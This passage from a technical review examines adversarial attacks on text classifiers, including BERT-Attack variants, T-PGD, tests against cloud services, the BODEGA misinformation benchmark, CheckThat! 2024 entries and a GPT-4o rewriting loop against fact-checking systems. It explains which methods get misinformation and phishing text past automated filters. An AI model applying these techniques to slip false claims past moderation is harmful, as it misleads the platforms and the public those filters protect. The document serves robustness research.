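Guo and colleagues optimised the distribution on a GPT-2 classifier and allowed up to 1,000 draws per text. The victim classifiers' original accuracies ranged from 93.0% to 97.5%. Each cell gives the accuracy after the attack and the average number of queries.

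| Victim | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.8%, 107 | 2.6%, 43 | 8.5%, 116 |
| ALBERT | 7.5%, 84 | 5.9%, 76 | 13.1%, 157 |
| RoBERTa | 10.7%, 130 | | 17.4%, 205 |
| XLNet | | | 12.1%, 149 |

The averages probably combine low query counts for easy texts with much higher counts for hard ones. On AG News, the attack failed against BERT on 8.8% of the texts. If each of those took all 1,000 draws, they account for 88 of the 107 queries in the average, and the other texts needed about 21 each. The same calculation gives about 17 on Yelp and 34 on IMDB. An attacker who gave up much earlier would probably still succeed on most of the texts where the attack worked.

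GBDA's results against BERT are slightly better than BERT-Attack's on all three datasets, and it used at most half as many queries. But the BERT-Attack results in the comparison are identical to those from 2020, so the two attacks were probably tested on different BERT classifiers.

Some of GBDA's successes are also doubtful. In one MNLI example, the premise says that pesticide levels should not exceed official criteria "where available". GBDA changed the hypothesis from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably correct for the new text. Guo and colleagues applied no further filter to the texts they sampled, so any text that changed the label counted as a success.

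They also found that a weaker penalty for changed meaning made the attack more aggressive and helped it fool other models with fewer queries. This supports the idea that texts transfer better when they go well past the decision boundary, but it also means an attacker may have to give up some of the original meaning for better transfer.

### T-PGD: gradient steps decoded by a masked language model

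T-PGD takes gradient steps on the token embeddings themselves. Instead of moving each resulting vector to the nearest word, Yuan and colleagues use a masked language model to turn the vectors back into text. The attacker fine-tunes a local BERT for the victim's task and then follows these steps:

1. Mask one random word and add a little random noise to the embeddings.
2. Run the embeddings through the first 7, 10 or 11 layers of the local BERT, depending on the dataset. Pass the result to the output layer that BERT used in pretraining to predict tokens, which produces a complete text.
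3. Submit the text to the victim if it is new and closer in meaning to the original than earlier attempts were. Stop if the victim mislabels it, its similarity is high enough and it contains no antonyms of the original words.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the local model's error and move the embeddings a little further.

If $\delta$ is the total change to the embeddings so far and $g$ is the gradient, the update is

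$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \text{Proj}\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj keeps the change within a set limit. After one small step, the vectors usually still decode to the same words, so T-PGD continues from the shifted vectors rather than the decoded words. The steps then add up until a word changes.

The error in step 4 includes a term that rewards the local model for reconstructing the original text. Without this term, the attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 97% to 100%, but similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

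The published rule for submitting texts can't exactly match what the program does. Under that rule, if the decoder ever reproduced the original text, the attack would never query the victim again, because the similarity would be 1 and no later text could beat it. Yet the attack averaged 211 queries per text against XLNet.

T-PGD succeeded on 94% to 97% of SST-2 texts against BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, using only the labels these models predicted. Against XLNet, it matched BERT-Attack's 97% success rate and changed 15% of the words, compared with BERT-Attack's 24%. However, BERT-Attack used the model's scores and needed only 67 queries. With a limit of 500 steps, T-PGD still succeeded 89% of the time and used about 90 queries.

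When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradients with random noise of the same size, the attack's success rate fell to between 47% and 57%. The local BERT's gradients therefore help even against other models.

The victim's labels are at least as important. T-PGD succeeded on 94.8% of texts when it could check its attempts against RoBERTa, but on 45.3% when it could check them only against BERT. Without access to RoBERTa, PSO, which uses no gradients, scored 0.6 points lower than T-PGD, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gradients make it easier to find good texts to try on the victim, but these results provide little evidence that they make a single finished text transfer better.

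Yuan and colleagues also ran GBDA and found success rates of only 54% to 78%. They may have allowed far fewer draws than the 1,000 that Guo and colleagues used. Against XLNet on SST-2, GBDA failed on 43% of the texts but averaged 103 queries. If that average includes the failures, and each failure used every draw allowed, the limit was at most about 240 draws.

### What the substitute has to share with the victim

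The substitute has to perform the same task as the victim, but it doesn't need the same training data. Guo and colleagues tested this by attacking restaurant and business reviews with a model trained on film reviews, and vice versa. The table shows their results against BERT.

| Victim's training data | Substitute | Substitute's training data | Accuracy after the attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
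| Yelp | GPT-2 | Yelp | 2.6% | 43 |
| Yelp | GPT-2 | IMDB | 26.1% | 319 |
| Yelp | BERT | IMDB | 19.3% | 235 |
| IMDB | GPT-2 | IMDB | 8.5% | 116 |
| IMDB | GPT-2 | Yelp | 11.1% | 138 |
| IMDB | BERT | Yelp | 15.4% | 192 |

Training the substitute on film reviews made the attack on the Yelp classifier much less efficient, while training it on Yelp reviews did little harm to the attack on the film-review classifier. This may be because Yelp reviews cover more subjects, so a model trained on them learns a wider range of opinion words.

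T-PGD depended even less on the local model's training data. Against a BERT trained on SST-2, it succeeded 97.0% of the time with a local model trained on the same data, 96.4% with one trained on Amazon product reviews and 93.3% with one trained on IMDB. The product reviews worked better than IMDB's film reviews, even though SST-2 is about films. But in these tests the attacker could also check each attempt against the victim, which can make up for a poor substitute.

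It is less clear how much a shared architecture helps. A BERT substitute did better than GPT-2 against the Yelp classifier but worse against the IMDB one. In the 2020 experiment, MNLI texts made against BERT or BERT-large fooled the other model much more often than texts made against ESIM fooled either one. On IMDB, however, BERT-large's accuracy was 86% on texts made against BERT and 87% on texts made against an LSTM.

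*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) compared many more pairs of models and found that adversarial texts consistently transferred better between models of the same type than between models of different types. BERT models were especially hard to fool with texts made against other types, apparently because they spread their attention over more words, so changing a few matters less. Character-level classifiers were also hard to fool with texts made against word-level or sub-word-level models.

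The same study found that texts made against BERT transferred slightly worse than those made against other types of model. Jin and colleagues found the opposite with TextFooler, and suggested that texts made against the more accurate model transfer better. An attacker therefore can't assume that the most accurate substitute is best.

These comparisons cover only a small range of victim models. The transfer tests for GBDA and T-PGD all used pretrained transformers, the family that includes BERT and GPT-2. Yuan and colleagues say they don't know how well T-PGD transfers to models without pretraining.

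### Tests on commercial services

An outsider usually doesn't know what model a commercial service runs or what data the company trained it on. *HQA-Attack* describes tests on the text-analysis services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, using 100 film reviews of at least 20 words each from the MR dataset. The limit was 350 queries, presumably per review. All three attacks used only the labels the services returned. Each table cell gives the similarity to the original review and the share of words changed.

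| Attack | Google Cloud | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 0.761, 7.2% | 0.783, 6.2% |
| LeapAttack | 0.732, 10.7% | 0.777, 7.2% |
| HQA-Attack | 0.818, 7.1% | 0.834, 6.2% |

A 7% change is about two words in a 25-word review. Against the paper's own BERT classifier, HQA-Attack changed 11.1% of the words in MR reviews and reached a similarity of 0.742, even with 1,000 queries. The commercial services therefore don't look any harder to fool, although the BERT test included shorter reviews, in which each changed word is a larger share of the text.

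The results cover the quality of the altered texts but don't include the attacks' success rate or the services' accuracy on the original reviews. The difference between HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer in words changed is negligible. On Alibaba Cloud, HQA-Attack's rate is lower by 0.007 percentage points, which is less than one word across all 100 reviews.

The setting may also have been stricter than necessary. According to *TextDecepter*, Google's service returned scores in 2020, and a customer who still received them could have used a score-based attack. None of the three attacks took its replacement words from a masked language model in these tests, so the results don't show how BERT-Attack would perform on either service.

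*HQA-Attack*, published in 2023, gives neither the date of its tests nor the versions of the services. Companies can replace the model behind a service without changing its name, so these figures describe the services as they were in 2023 or earlier and may no longer apply. LimeAttack's results on GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, each also based on 100 reviews, are for models that OpenAI has since replaced.

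### What mail defenders saw in 2026

Two email security companies reported large phishing campaigns in 2026 that tried to confuse automated filters. In both cases, the attackers hid or padded text instead of replacing words with a language model's suggestions.

Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that used hidden characters heavily for about three months from February and sent more than 2.3 million such messages on its busiest days. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reported more than a million phishing messages since April that contained padding recipients couldn't see. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* had already described a rise in hidden text, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025.

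Microsoft says that other protections, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links in the message, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the hidden characters. TNW concluded in *An AI hacking trick is now being used* that the evasion had failed. That seems fair for Microsoft's filters, but even 1% of 2.3 million messages is 23,000 in a day, and Microsoft doesn't say what happened to the rest. The senders kept using the method for months, perhaps because it worked better against other companies' filters or they weren't measuring the results. Barracuda doesn't report how many messages got through.

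The 99% also measures a whole mail system, whereas the experiments with BERT-Attack test only a text classifier. A mail system may still block a message that fools its classifier if the message comes from a suspicious address.

These reports also don't rule out that attackers use word substitutions. Microsoft found the campaign it reported by searching for characters that rarely appear in ordinary mail. That search would have missed a good substitution, which uses ordinary words in a plausible sentence. The companies' counts would also omit any messages that fooled every filter.

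## Tests on misinformation classifiers

Social networks use text classifiers to filter posts, so people who spread misinformation have a reason to fool the classifiers. Przybyła and colleagues created the BODEGA benchmark to measure how well existing attacks would do this. BERT-Attack did best overall of the eight attacks they tested. In a later competition, four of the six teams built on BERT-Attack or borrowed its method of ranking words.

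### Four tasks, four victims and two goals

BODEGA uses four existing datasets. In each of them, the classifier has to separate credible from non-credible texts.

| Task | What makes a text non-credible | Training texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | The article comes from a strongly partisan outlet | 60,235 | 400 |
| Propaganda | The sentence uses a propaganda technique | 12,675 | 416 |
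| Fact-checking | Passages from Wikipedia refute the claim | 172,763 | 405 |
| Rumours | The Twitter thread starts with a post that has no reliable source | 8,694 | 415 |

Some of the labels are rough. For biased news, journalists rated whole outlets, so a fair article from a partisan website still counts as non-credible.

The attacker may change any part of a text, including the Wikipedia passages and other users' replies. Przybyła and colleagues justify this by noting that vandals often alter Wikipedia and that an attacker could post replies from anonymous accounts. Both are possible, but someone trying to get a single false claim past a filter would normally control only the claim, so the results for fact-checking and rumours are probably better than most attackers could achieve.

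The victim models were BERT, two versions of Google's Gemma language model with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a BiLSTM, a small LSTM that reads text in both directions. All eight attacks came from the OpenAttack library. BERT-Attack, BAE, TextFooler, PWWS, PSO and the 2018 genetic attack mainly replace words. DeepWordBug misspells important words, and SCPN paraphrases whole sentences.

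The researchers ran every attack with two goals. In the untargeted tests, any change in the classifier's answer counted as a success. In the targeted tests, the attack had to make the classifier accept a non-credible text that it had correctly flagged, which is what a propagandist wants. Across four tasks, eight attacks, four victim classifiers and two goals, they ran 256 experiments, all without a limit on the number of queries.

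### The BODEGA score

Most papers set a minimum similarity and then count the texts that fool the victim. Przybyła and colleagues saw no easy way to choose a minimum that would guarantee the correct label still applied. BODEGA instead gives each altered text $x'$ a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x') = \text{Con} \times \text{Sem} \times \text{Char}$$

Con is 1 if the victim's label changed and 0 if it didn't. Sem is the semantic similarity according to BLEURT, a neural network that rates how closely two sentences agree in meaning. For longer texts, the program pairs up the sentences of the two versions and averages their ratings. Char measures how similar the texts look:

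$$\text{Char} = 1 - \frac{d(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

Here $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one can insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and $|x|$ is the length of $x$ in characters.

In the earlier propaganda example, BERT-Attack replaced "Despite" with "Given" at the start of a 131-character sentence. This takes six character edits, so Char is $1 - 6/131 \approx 0.95$. If the BLEURT score for the two sentences were 0.80 (an invented figure), the overall score would be $1 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$. If the classifier had still labelled the sentence "propaganda", the overall score would be 0.

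An experiment's BODEGA score is the average over all attacked texts, with failed attacks counted as 0. An attack scores 0.45 if it succeeds on 90% of texts with an average similarity of 0.5, or on 50% with an average similarity of 0.9. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

The formula also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from ones that alter the text's meaning. In one of BERT-Attack's best-scoring fact-checking examples, the attack changed "1986" to "1987" in the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film. Changing one digit hardly affects the character score, but it made a true claim false, so the classifier's answer should have changed.

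### BERT-Attack's results

The table gives averages over the four victims. The targeted averages come from the separate results for each victim.

| Task | BERT-Attack, untargeted: score, success, queries | BAE, untargeted: score, success, queries | BERT-Attack, targeted: success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.56, 90%, 910 | 0.36, 60%, 589 | 85%, 1,098 |
| Propaganda | 0.46, 72%, 76 | 0.14, 21%, 33 | 84%, 89 |
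| Fact-checking | 0.57, 83%, 153 | 0.35, 53%, 79 | 76%, 190 |
| Rumours | 0.25, 62%, 860 | 0.10, 24%, 311 | 89%, 240 |

BERT-Attack had the highest untargeted score on every task except propaganda. There, the genetic attack scored 0.49, but it used 887 queries per sentence.

BAE did much worse than BERT-Attack, although it also ranks words by importance and takes its candidates from BERT. Przybyła and colleagues attribute the gap to small implementation details but don't specify them. Ranking the words of an average propaganda sentence takes about 25 queries, which leaves about 8 for testing BAE's candidates and about 51 for testing BERT-Attack's. BAE therefore seems to discard most of its candidates before testing them on the victim, probably because of its strict similarity filter. The filter achieved little by BODEGA's measure, since the successful propaganda texts had an average semantic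 score of 0.71 for BAE and 0.69 for BERT-Attack.

Rumour detection was the hardest task to attack in the untargeted tests. The researchers suggest that each post in a thread gives the classifier another clue, so the attack has to change many of them. They also suggest that Twitter language differs from the text BERT was trained on. But BERT-Attack made the classifiers accept 89% of the rumours they had correctly flagged, using only 240 queries. Making a credible thread look like a rumour must be much harder, but few attackers would want to do that.

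### Are larger models easier to fool?

Przybyła and colleagues report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT, and conclude that newer large language models are usually more vulnerable. The table shows the best attack's score in each test, with the targeted result first and the untargeted result second.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
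| Biased news | 0.61, 0.64 | 0.57, 0.60 | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.31, 0.45 |
| Propaganda | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.53, 0.44 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59, 0.61 | 0.41, 0.53 | 0.50, 0.57 | 0.52, 0.58 |
| Rumours | 0.62, 0.32 | 0.39, 0.20 | 0.41, 0.30 | 0.44, 0.21 |

The 27% figure comes from targeted fact-checking, where BERT-Attack scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT. Its success rate was 80% against Gemma 7B and 62% against BERT, a difference too large to be chance. On biased news, however, it scored 0.31 against Gemma 7B and 0.57 against BERT, so the larger model was much harder to attack. In the untargeted tests, Gemma 7B had the lowest score on biased news and propaganda and was almost level with BERT on rumours. The conclusion that larger models are weaker therefore depends on the targeted tests, where it holds for only three of the four tasks.

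Which model is more vulnerable also depends on the attack. On targeted fact-checking, the test that produced the 27%, five of the eight attacks scored lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT. TextFooler fell from 0.29 to 0.24, and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, fell from 0.22 to 0.02. The two attacks that take their words from BERT both scored higher against Gemma. They also did so on propaganda, where TextFooler again scored lower. This pattern fits Garg and Ramakrishnan's suspicion that BERT tends to propose words that a BERT classifier handles well. If they are right, part of the 27% reflects BERT-Attack's weakness against BERT rather than a weakness in Gemma.

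Later tests on the same task, with a limit of 50 queries, gave the opposite result. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, the best attack on fact-checking scored 0.38 against BERT and 0.30 against each version of Gemma.

The victim models differed in training as well as size. The researchers fine-tuned all of BERT's parameters, but for Gemma they used QLoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added parameters and storing the rest at reduced precision. Testing the effect of size would require models from one family, trained in the same way. The two Gemma models come closest, and the larger one was harder to fool on biased news and propaganda but slightly easier on fact-checking. The results do support the weaker claim that a model that classifies ordinary texts better isn't necessarily harder to fool. Gemma 7B was better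 than BERT at fact-checking before the attacks.

### The CheckThat! 2024 competition

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition based on BODEGA. Six teams attacked classifiers on the four BODEGA tasks and a new one, in which the classifier decides whether a tweet supports a known false claim about COVID-19. The victims were the BiLSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model trained to resist BERT-Attack, which the organisers revealed only a week before the deadline. The attacks were untargeted, and the teams could see the victims' scores and send unlimited queries.

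The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score over the 15 combinations of task and victim. They ran BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug for reference.

| Rank | Team | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenFact | CLARE on short texts, synonym search on long ones | 0.746 |
| 2 | TextTrojaners | BeamAttack, a beam search over words proposed by RoBERTa | 0.707 |
| 3 | TurQUaz | Genetic search over look-alike characters and split words | 0.486 |
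| 4 | Palöri | Synonyms for words that RoBERTa ranks as important | 0.478 |
| – | BERT-Attack | | 0.426 |
| 5 | MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters in important words | 0.385 |
| 6 | SINAI | Look-alike characters, found by exhaustive search | 0.351 |
| – | DeepWordBug | | 0.268 |

The ranking does not account for the number of queries. Against BERT, BeamAttack, one of the two leaders, used 4,328 queries per biased-news article and 10,619 per rumour thread, compared with 648 and 774 for BERT-Attack. OpenFact submitted no query counts, so the efficiency of the winning entry is unknown. In the later 50-query tests, a reduced version of BeamAttack fooled BERT on only 10% of fact-checking texts and none of the news articles.

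TurQUaz may be the most worrying entry for filter operators. It fooled BERT on every fact-checking text with an average of 71 queries, while BERT-Attack fooled it on 77% with an average of 147 queries. TurQUaz's methods are cruder than replacing words, and a filter could undo many of them by converting look-alike characters back to ordinary letters. The BODEGA score may be a poor guide to quality, since human judges ranked the teams in almost the opposite order.

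### How the winners changed BERT-Attack

Lewoniewski and colleagues, the OpenFact team, started with OpenAttack's version of BERT-Attack. Their first variant, BAm, doubles the number of candidates per word from 36 to 72 and lowers the minimum BERT score for a candidate from 0.3 to 0.2. The table compares the two attacks on the BERT victim. The last column shows the increase in queries divided by the increase in success rate, which is approximate because the success rates are rounded.

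| Task | Success: BERT-Attack, BAm | Queries: BERT-Attack, BAm | Extra queries per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 69%, 80% | 80, 114 | 300 |
| COVID-19 | 75%, 78% | 158, 244 | 2,900 |
| Biased news | 96%, 99% | 615, 723 | 3,600 |
| Rumours | 43%, 50% | 763, 1,224 | 6,600 |
| Fact-checking | 78%, 78% | 146, 146 | |

The larger candidate list was worthwhile on the propaganda task, but on the rumour task each additional success took nearly four times as many queries as the average success with the original settings.

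The fact-checking row almost certainly contains a mistake. All its figures are the same for both attacks, including a query count of 145.93. Both attacks failed on 22% of the texts, and BAm should have tried more candidates on those texts before stopping. Against the BiLSTM on the same task, BAm used 37% more queries and gained three percentage points. The team probably copied the BERT-Attack results into the BAm column.

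Their second variant, BAm2, tries the candidate replacements for every word and ranks each word by its most damaging replacement, instead of by the effect of hiding the word. PWWS and CLARE use similar information, which takes many queries to collect. With 36 candidates per word, ranking could take almost 1,500 queries for a 41-word fact-checking text and about 25,000 for a 700-word article. The team reports no query counts for BAm2.

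BAm2 then replaces the highest-ranked word with its best candidate. If that fails, it replaces two words, and it continues up to seven, with longer candidate lists in later rounds. After the first round, it stops filtering out stop words, so "not" becomes a possible replacement, and in the last round it also tries digits and punctuation marks. These replacements are some of the easiest ways to change whether a claim is true.

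When BAm2 failed, the team ran a genetic search with a population of 40 texts, twice OpenAttack's default. On fact-checking, the combination fooled BERT on 97% of texts and the BiLSTM on all of them. BAm had fooled the BiLSTM on 89% and, if the doubtful row is right, BERT on 78%. The team reports results only for the new ranking and the genetic search together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

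The team then tried other sources of replacement words. A greedy search using synonyms from a table of word vectors, with TextFooler as a backup, raised the BODEGA score against BERT on fact-checking from 0.66 to 0.74, even though the success rate fell to 94%. CLARE, which can also insert and merge words, raised the score to 0.80 and succeeded every time.

CLARE was too slow to finish the long texts before the deadline, so the team used it for propaganda, fact-checking and COVID-19, and used the synonym search for biased news and rumours. The final submission's scores closely match those of the two methods, so the winning entry apparently contained no version of BERT-Attack. Like BERT-Attack, CLARE takes words from a masked language model, so the entry did keep that idea for the short texts.

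### A problem with the semantic scores

Much of the winners' lead over BERT-Attack comes from the semantic part of the BODEGA score, and the semantic scores are hard to trust. Against the BiLSTM on biased news, BERT-Attack succeeded on 98% of the articles and OpenFact on 97%, and both had a character score of 0.99. Their semantic scores of 0.66 and 0.93 account for the whole gap between their BODEGA scores of 0.64 and 0.89. On rumours, with BERT as the victim, OpenFact's semantic score was twice BERT-Attack's (0.86 and 0.43), although OpenFact changed slightly more characters.

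In the 50-query tests on Gemma 7B, the random-order version of BERT-Attack had a semantic score of 0.68 on the news articles that fooled the model, although it had changed only about 0.3% of their characters. That is less than one character per sentence on average, so most sentences must have been intact. The score for a long text is an average over its sentences, so the intact ones should have pulled it close to 1. TREPAT, the rewriting attack from the same tests, changed about the same share of characters and scored 0.94.

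Formatting is one possible cause. Many attacks return text with altered capitalization and spacing, which could lower the rating of every sentence or confuse the program that splits the text into sentences. Przybyła and colleagues say their scoring ignores such differences, but something other than the replaced words seems to be lowering BERT-Attack's scores. With OpenFact's semantic score, BERT-Attack would have reached 0.90 in the BiLSTM test and narrowly beaten the winners. The success rates don't have this problem, so they are safer to compare on long texts.

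### Palöri: ranking words without asking the victim

*Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6* (He, Song and Massey, 2024) presents an attack that ranks words without querying the victim classifier. The attacker runs the text through a local copy of RoBERTa, first unchanged and then with each word masked in turn, and ranks highest the words whose masking changes RoBERTa's output probabilities most. The attacker then tests replacements on the victim one word at a time, as in BERT-Attack.

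The replacements are synonyms from GloVe, a table of word vectors. The team built its synonym dictionary from the vocabulary of film reviews, so the dictionary lacks many words that occur in tweets and news. For those words, RoBERTa generates candidates and BLEURT ranks them by similarity.

Against BERT, Palöri fooled the propaganda classifier on 97% of texts with 65 queries per text, compared with 70% and 80 queries for BERT-Attack. On biased news, both attacks succeeded 96% of the time, but Palöri used about 150 fewer queries per article. On rumours, Palöri succeeded about as often as BERT-Attack but used 1,077 queries per text instead of 774.

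The higher success on propaganda may have little to do with the ranking. Palöri is allowed to change up to half of the words in a text, while OpenAttack's BERT-Attack is allowed to change only about a fifth. RoBERTa also has no information about the victim's task, so the words it finds important to the sentence in general may not be the ones a propaganda classifier depends on. He and colleagues don't compare their ranking with a random order, which would have shown whether it helps.

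Palöri's way of ranking words is still promising for attackers who can make only a few queries. With a limit of 50, BERT-Attack can't finish ranking the words of a news article, whereas Palöri could use all 50 to test replacements. Its ranking would also work if the victim classifier returned only labels, although the next step uses the classifier's scores to choose between candidates.

### Rewriting with generative language models

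Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024), in *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, replaced BERT with a generative language model, Mistral 7B (2023), as the source of substitute words. They ranked words by importance much as BERT-Attack does, then asked the model for words similar to each important word in the context of its sentence. The attack fooled a BERT classifier on 92% of propaganda texts and 94% of fact-checking texts, well above BERT-Attack's success rates. But it altered the texts more, so its BODEGA scores were no higher (0.42 and 0.47, compared with 0.43 and 0.53). The team submitted its look-alike character attack instead.

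TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, so a single change can cover several words, such as replacing "is resulting in" with "has caused", while BERT-Attack replaces one word at a time.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* compares six models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, and none was best on every task. The wording of the request made only a small difference. Asking for a less formal style worked best on news and Wikipedia text, and asking for a more formal style worked best on tweets. Changing a text's style may make it less like the classifier's training data while preserving its meaning.

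With 50 queries per text, TREPAT or its simpler variant had the best BODEGA score in 15 of 16 combinations of task and victim classifier, including one tie. BERT-Attack was competitive only on propaganda, where the texts are single sentences. The language models TREPAT uses often replace crude or offensive expressions with euphemisms, which look out of place in an angry post.

TREPAT still needs the victim's scores. The attack in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) does not, and it is limited to ten queries per claim. Its victims were four fact-checking systems that look for evidence before judging a claim. One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and after each failure a second copy revises the instructions for the next attempt.

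This attack fooled the three modern systems on a fifth to two-fifths of the claims and an older keyword-search system almost every time. CLARE, TextFooler and two other older attacks fooled the modern systems on fewer than one claim in twenty. The test did not include BERT-Attack.

The comparison strongly favours the rewriting attack, which could try its texts on the real systems. The older attacks need scores that these systems don't return, so the researchers had to run them on a substitute model. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that rewriting itself explains most of the gap, since a version without the second copy of GPT-4o also did far better than the older attacks. That version could also query the real systems, so its results don't separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of access. Ten queries would also be too few for TextFooler to rank the words of an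 average claim, which has about 100 characters.

Some of the rewritten claims may not mean quite the same thing as the originals. Successful rewrites often contained words such as "might" and "reportedly". If a false claim says that a senator took bribes, the claim that the senator "reportedly" took bribes could still be true, in which case a system that accepted it would be correct.

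## Whether people think the altered texts keep their meaning

If an attack changes a text's correct label, a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. At CheckThat! 2024, one team's attack turned "Grease did not have a soundtrack" into "Grease did include a soundtrack". A fact-checking classifier that rejected the first claim and accepted the second would be right both times, but the attack would still count as a success.

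Reported success rates need to be corrected for altered texts whose correct label has changed. If $S$ is the success rate and $v$ is the share of successes that keep their correct label, the attack has exposed real errors on only $S \times v$ of the texts. With $S = 90\%$ and $v = 10\%$, that is 9%. The program stops at the first text that changes the classifier's prediction, so a careful attacker could do better by rejecting texts whose correct label has changed and letting the search continue.

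Some researchers have estimated $v$ by asking people for the correct label of altered texts, and others by asking whether the texts kept their meaning. The answers to these two questions are very different.

### Why words that fit are often wrong

The substitute words that BERT proposes fit the context but may not keep the meaning. A wrong name or date can fit as well as an antonym does. Li and colleagues filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks, but this filter would not catch a wrong name or date.

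The search makes the problem worse, because the candidate that lowers the score most is often one that really changes the answer.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser and colleagues used the training data to check which label each replaced word and its replacement were most associated with. On Yelp, 75% of the words that BERT-Attack replaced were relatively most common in reviews with the correct label, compared with 36% of the replacements. On AG News, the share fell from 66% to 23%. Many of the replacements are therefore more typical of a different label, so some of the classifier's changed predictions may be reasonable.

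### The ratings in the original paper

Li and colleagues mixed 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, asked three people to label them, and took the majority label for each text. The raters also scored grammar and meaning from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Texts | Correct labels | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Original | 91% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| IMDB | Altered | 85% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
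| MNLI | Original | 90% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| MNLI | Altered | 70% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

With only 100 texts of each kind, the six-point drop on IMDB could be due to chance, but the 20-point drop on MNLI is too large for that. If the rated texts were typical successes, dividing accuracy on the altered texts by accuracy on the originals gives a rough value for $v$ of 93% on IMDB and 78% on MNLI. BERT-Attack's success rate would then fall from about 87% to 82% on IMDB, and from 86% to 67% on MNLI premises.

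Li and colleagues explain the MNLI result by noting that the two sentences in a pair share many words, so changing one makes the pair harder for people to judge. One of their examples suggests that the correct answer may have changed too. The attack replaced "Some" with "Many" in "Some rooms have balconies", which was paired with a sentence saying that all of the rooms have them. The classifier's answer changed from "contradiction" to "neutral". Strictly speaking, neither version contradicts the second sentence, so "neutral" is a defensible answer.

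*AdvExpander* (2020) reports a similar problem with TextFooler on QQP, a dataset of question pairs in which the classifier decides whether the two questions mean the same thing. Three crowd workers labelled each of 200 altered pairs, and their accuracy was only 71.5%. Most of the errors came from poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

The meaning scores in the 2020 paper are less useful than the labels. The original texts scored only about 4 out of 5, but a text compared with itself would have scored 5. The raters can't have been comparing each text with its original, so the scores probably reflect how much sense each text made by itself.

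### BERT-Attack's best texts

For the BODEGA benchmark, Przybyła and colleagues examined BERT-Attack's successes against the BiLSTM, the weakest of their four classifiers. They took the 20 texts with the highest BODEGA scores in each task and judged for themselves how much each differed from the original.

| Task | Texts that kept their meaning | Most common kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 19 of 20 | 13 limited to a few minor sentences, 6 synonyms |
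| Propaganda | 20 of 20 | 10 synonyms, 5 typographic changes |
| Fact-checking | 15 of 20 | 8 typographic changes, 5 large changes of meaning |
| Rumours | 12 of 20 | 8 large changes of meaning, 5 synonyms |

Of the 80 texts, 66 (82.5%) passed. Some attacks succeeded with a single small edit. Replacing "homes" with "houses" in a sentence about hurricane damage changed the propaganda classifier's answer, and in a fact-checking text, replacing a comma with a question mark was enough.

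Other texts passed because Przybyła and colleagues judged whether the credibility label still applied, not whether every statement kept its meaning. One news article reported that the Syrian army had retaken "east Aleppo", which the attack changed to "south Aleppo". The new sentence is wrong, but the article comes from the same partisan outlet and makes the same general point, so its label doesn't change.

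The 82.5% figure covers only the best cases. BERT-Attack fooled the BiLSTM on about 330 to 390 texts per task, so the top 20 are the best 5% or 6% of its successes. Even among these, a quarter failed on the fact-checking task.

### Random texts from the competition

Przybyła and colleagues, who organised CheckThat! 2024, randomly sampled 100 altered fact-checking texts from each team's successful attacks on the RoBERTa classifier trained to resist BERT-Attack. One participant and one organiser read each altered text alongside its original, with the differences highlighted, and rated the change as "preserves the meaning", "changes the meaning" or "makes no sense". A third person settled disagreements.

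The last column below multiplies the share that kept their meaning by the success rate.

| Team | Method on these texts | Kept their meaning | Automatic semantic score | Success rate | Successes that kept their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 99% | 0.89 | 50% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters | 96% | 0.78 | 68% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 62% | 0.75 | 100% | 62% |
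| Palöri | Synonyms and words from RoBERTa | 14% | 0.68 | 100% | 14% |
| OpenFact | CLARE | 11% | 0.82 | 100% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Words from RoBERTa | 7% | 0.84 | 100% | 7% |

By this measure, the two teams that led the official ranking come last. The raters' agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the gap between the character-based and word-based attacks is far too large for that to matter.

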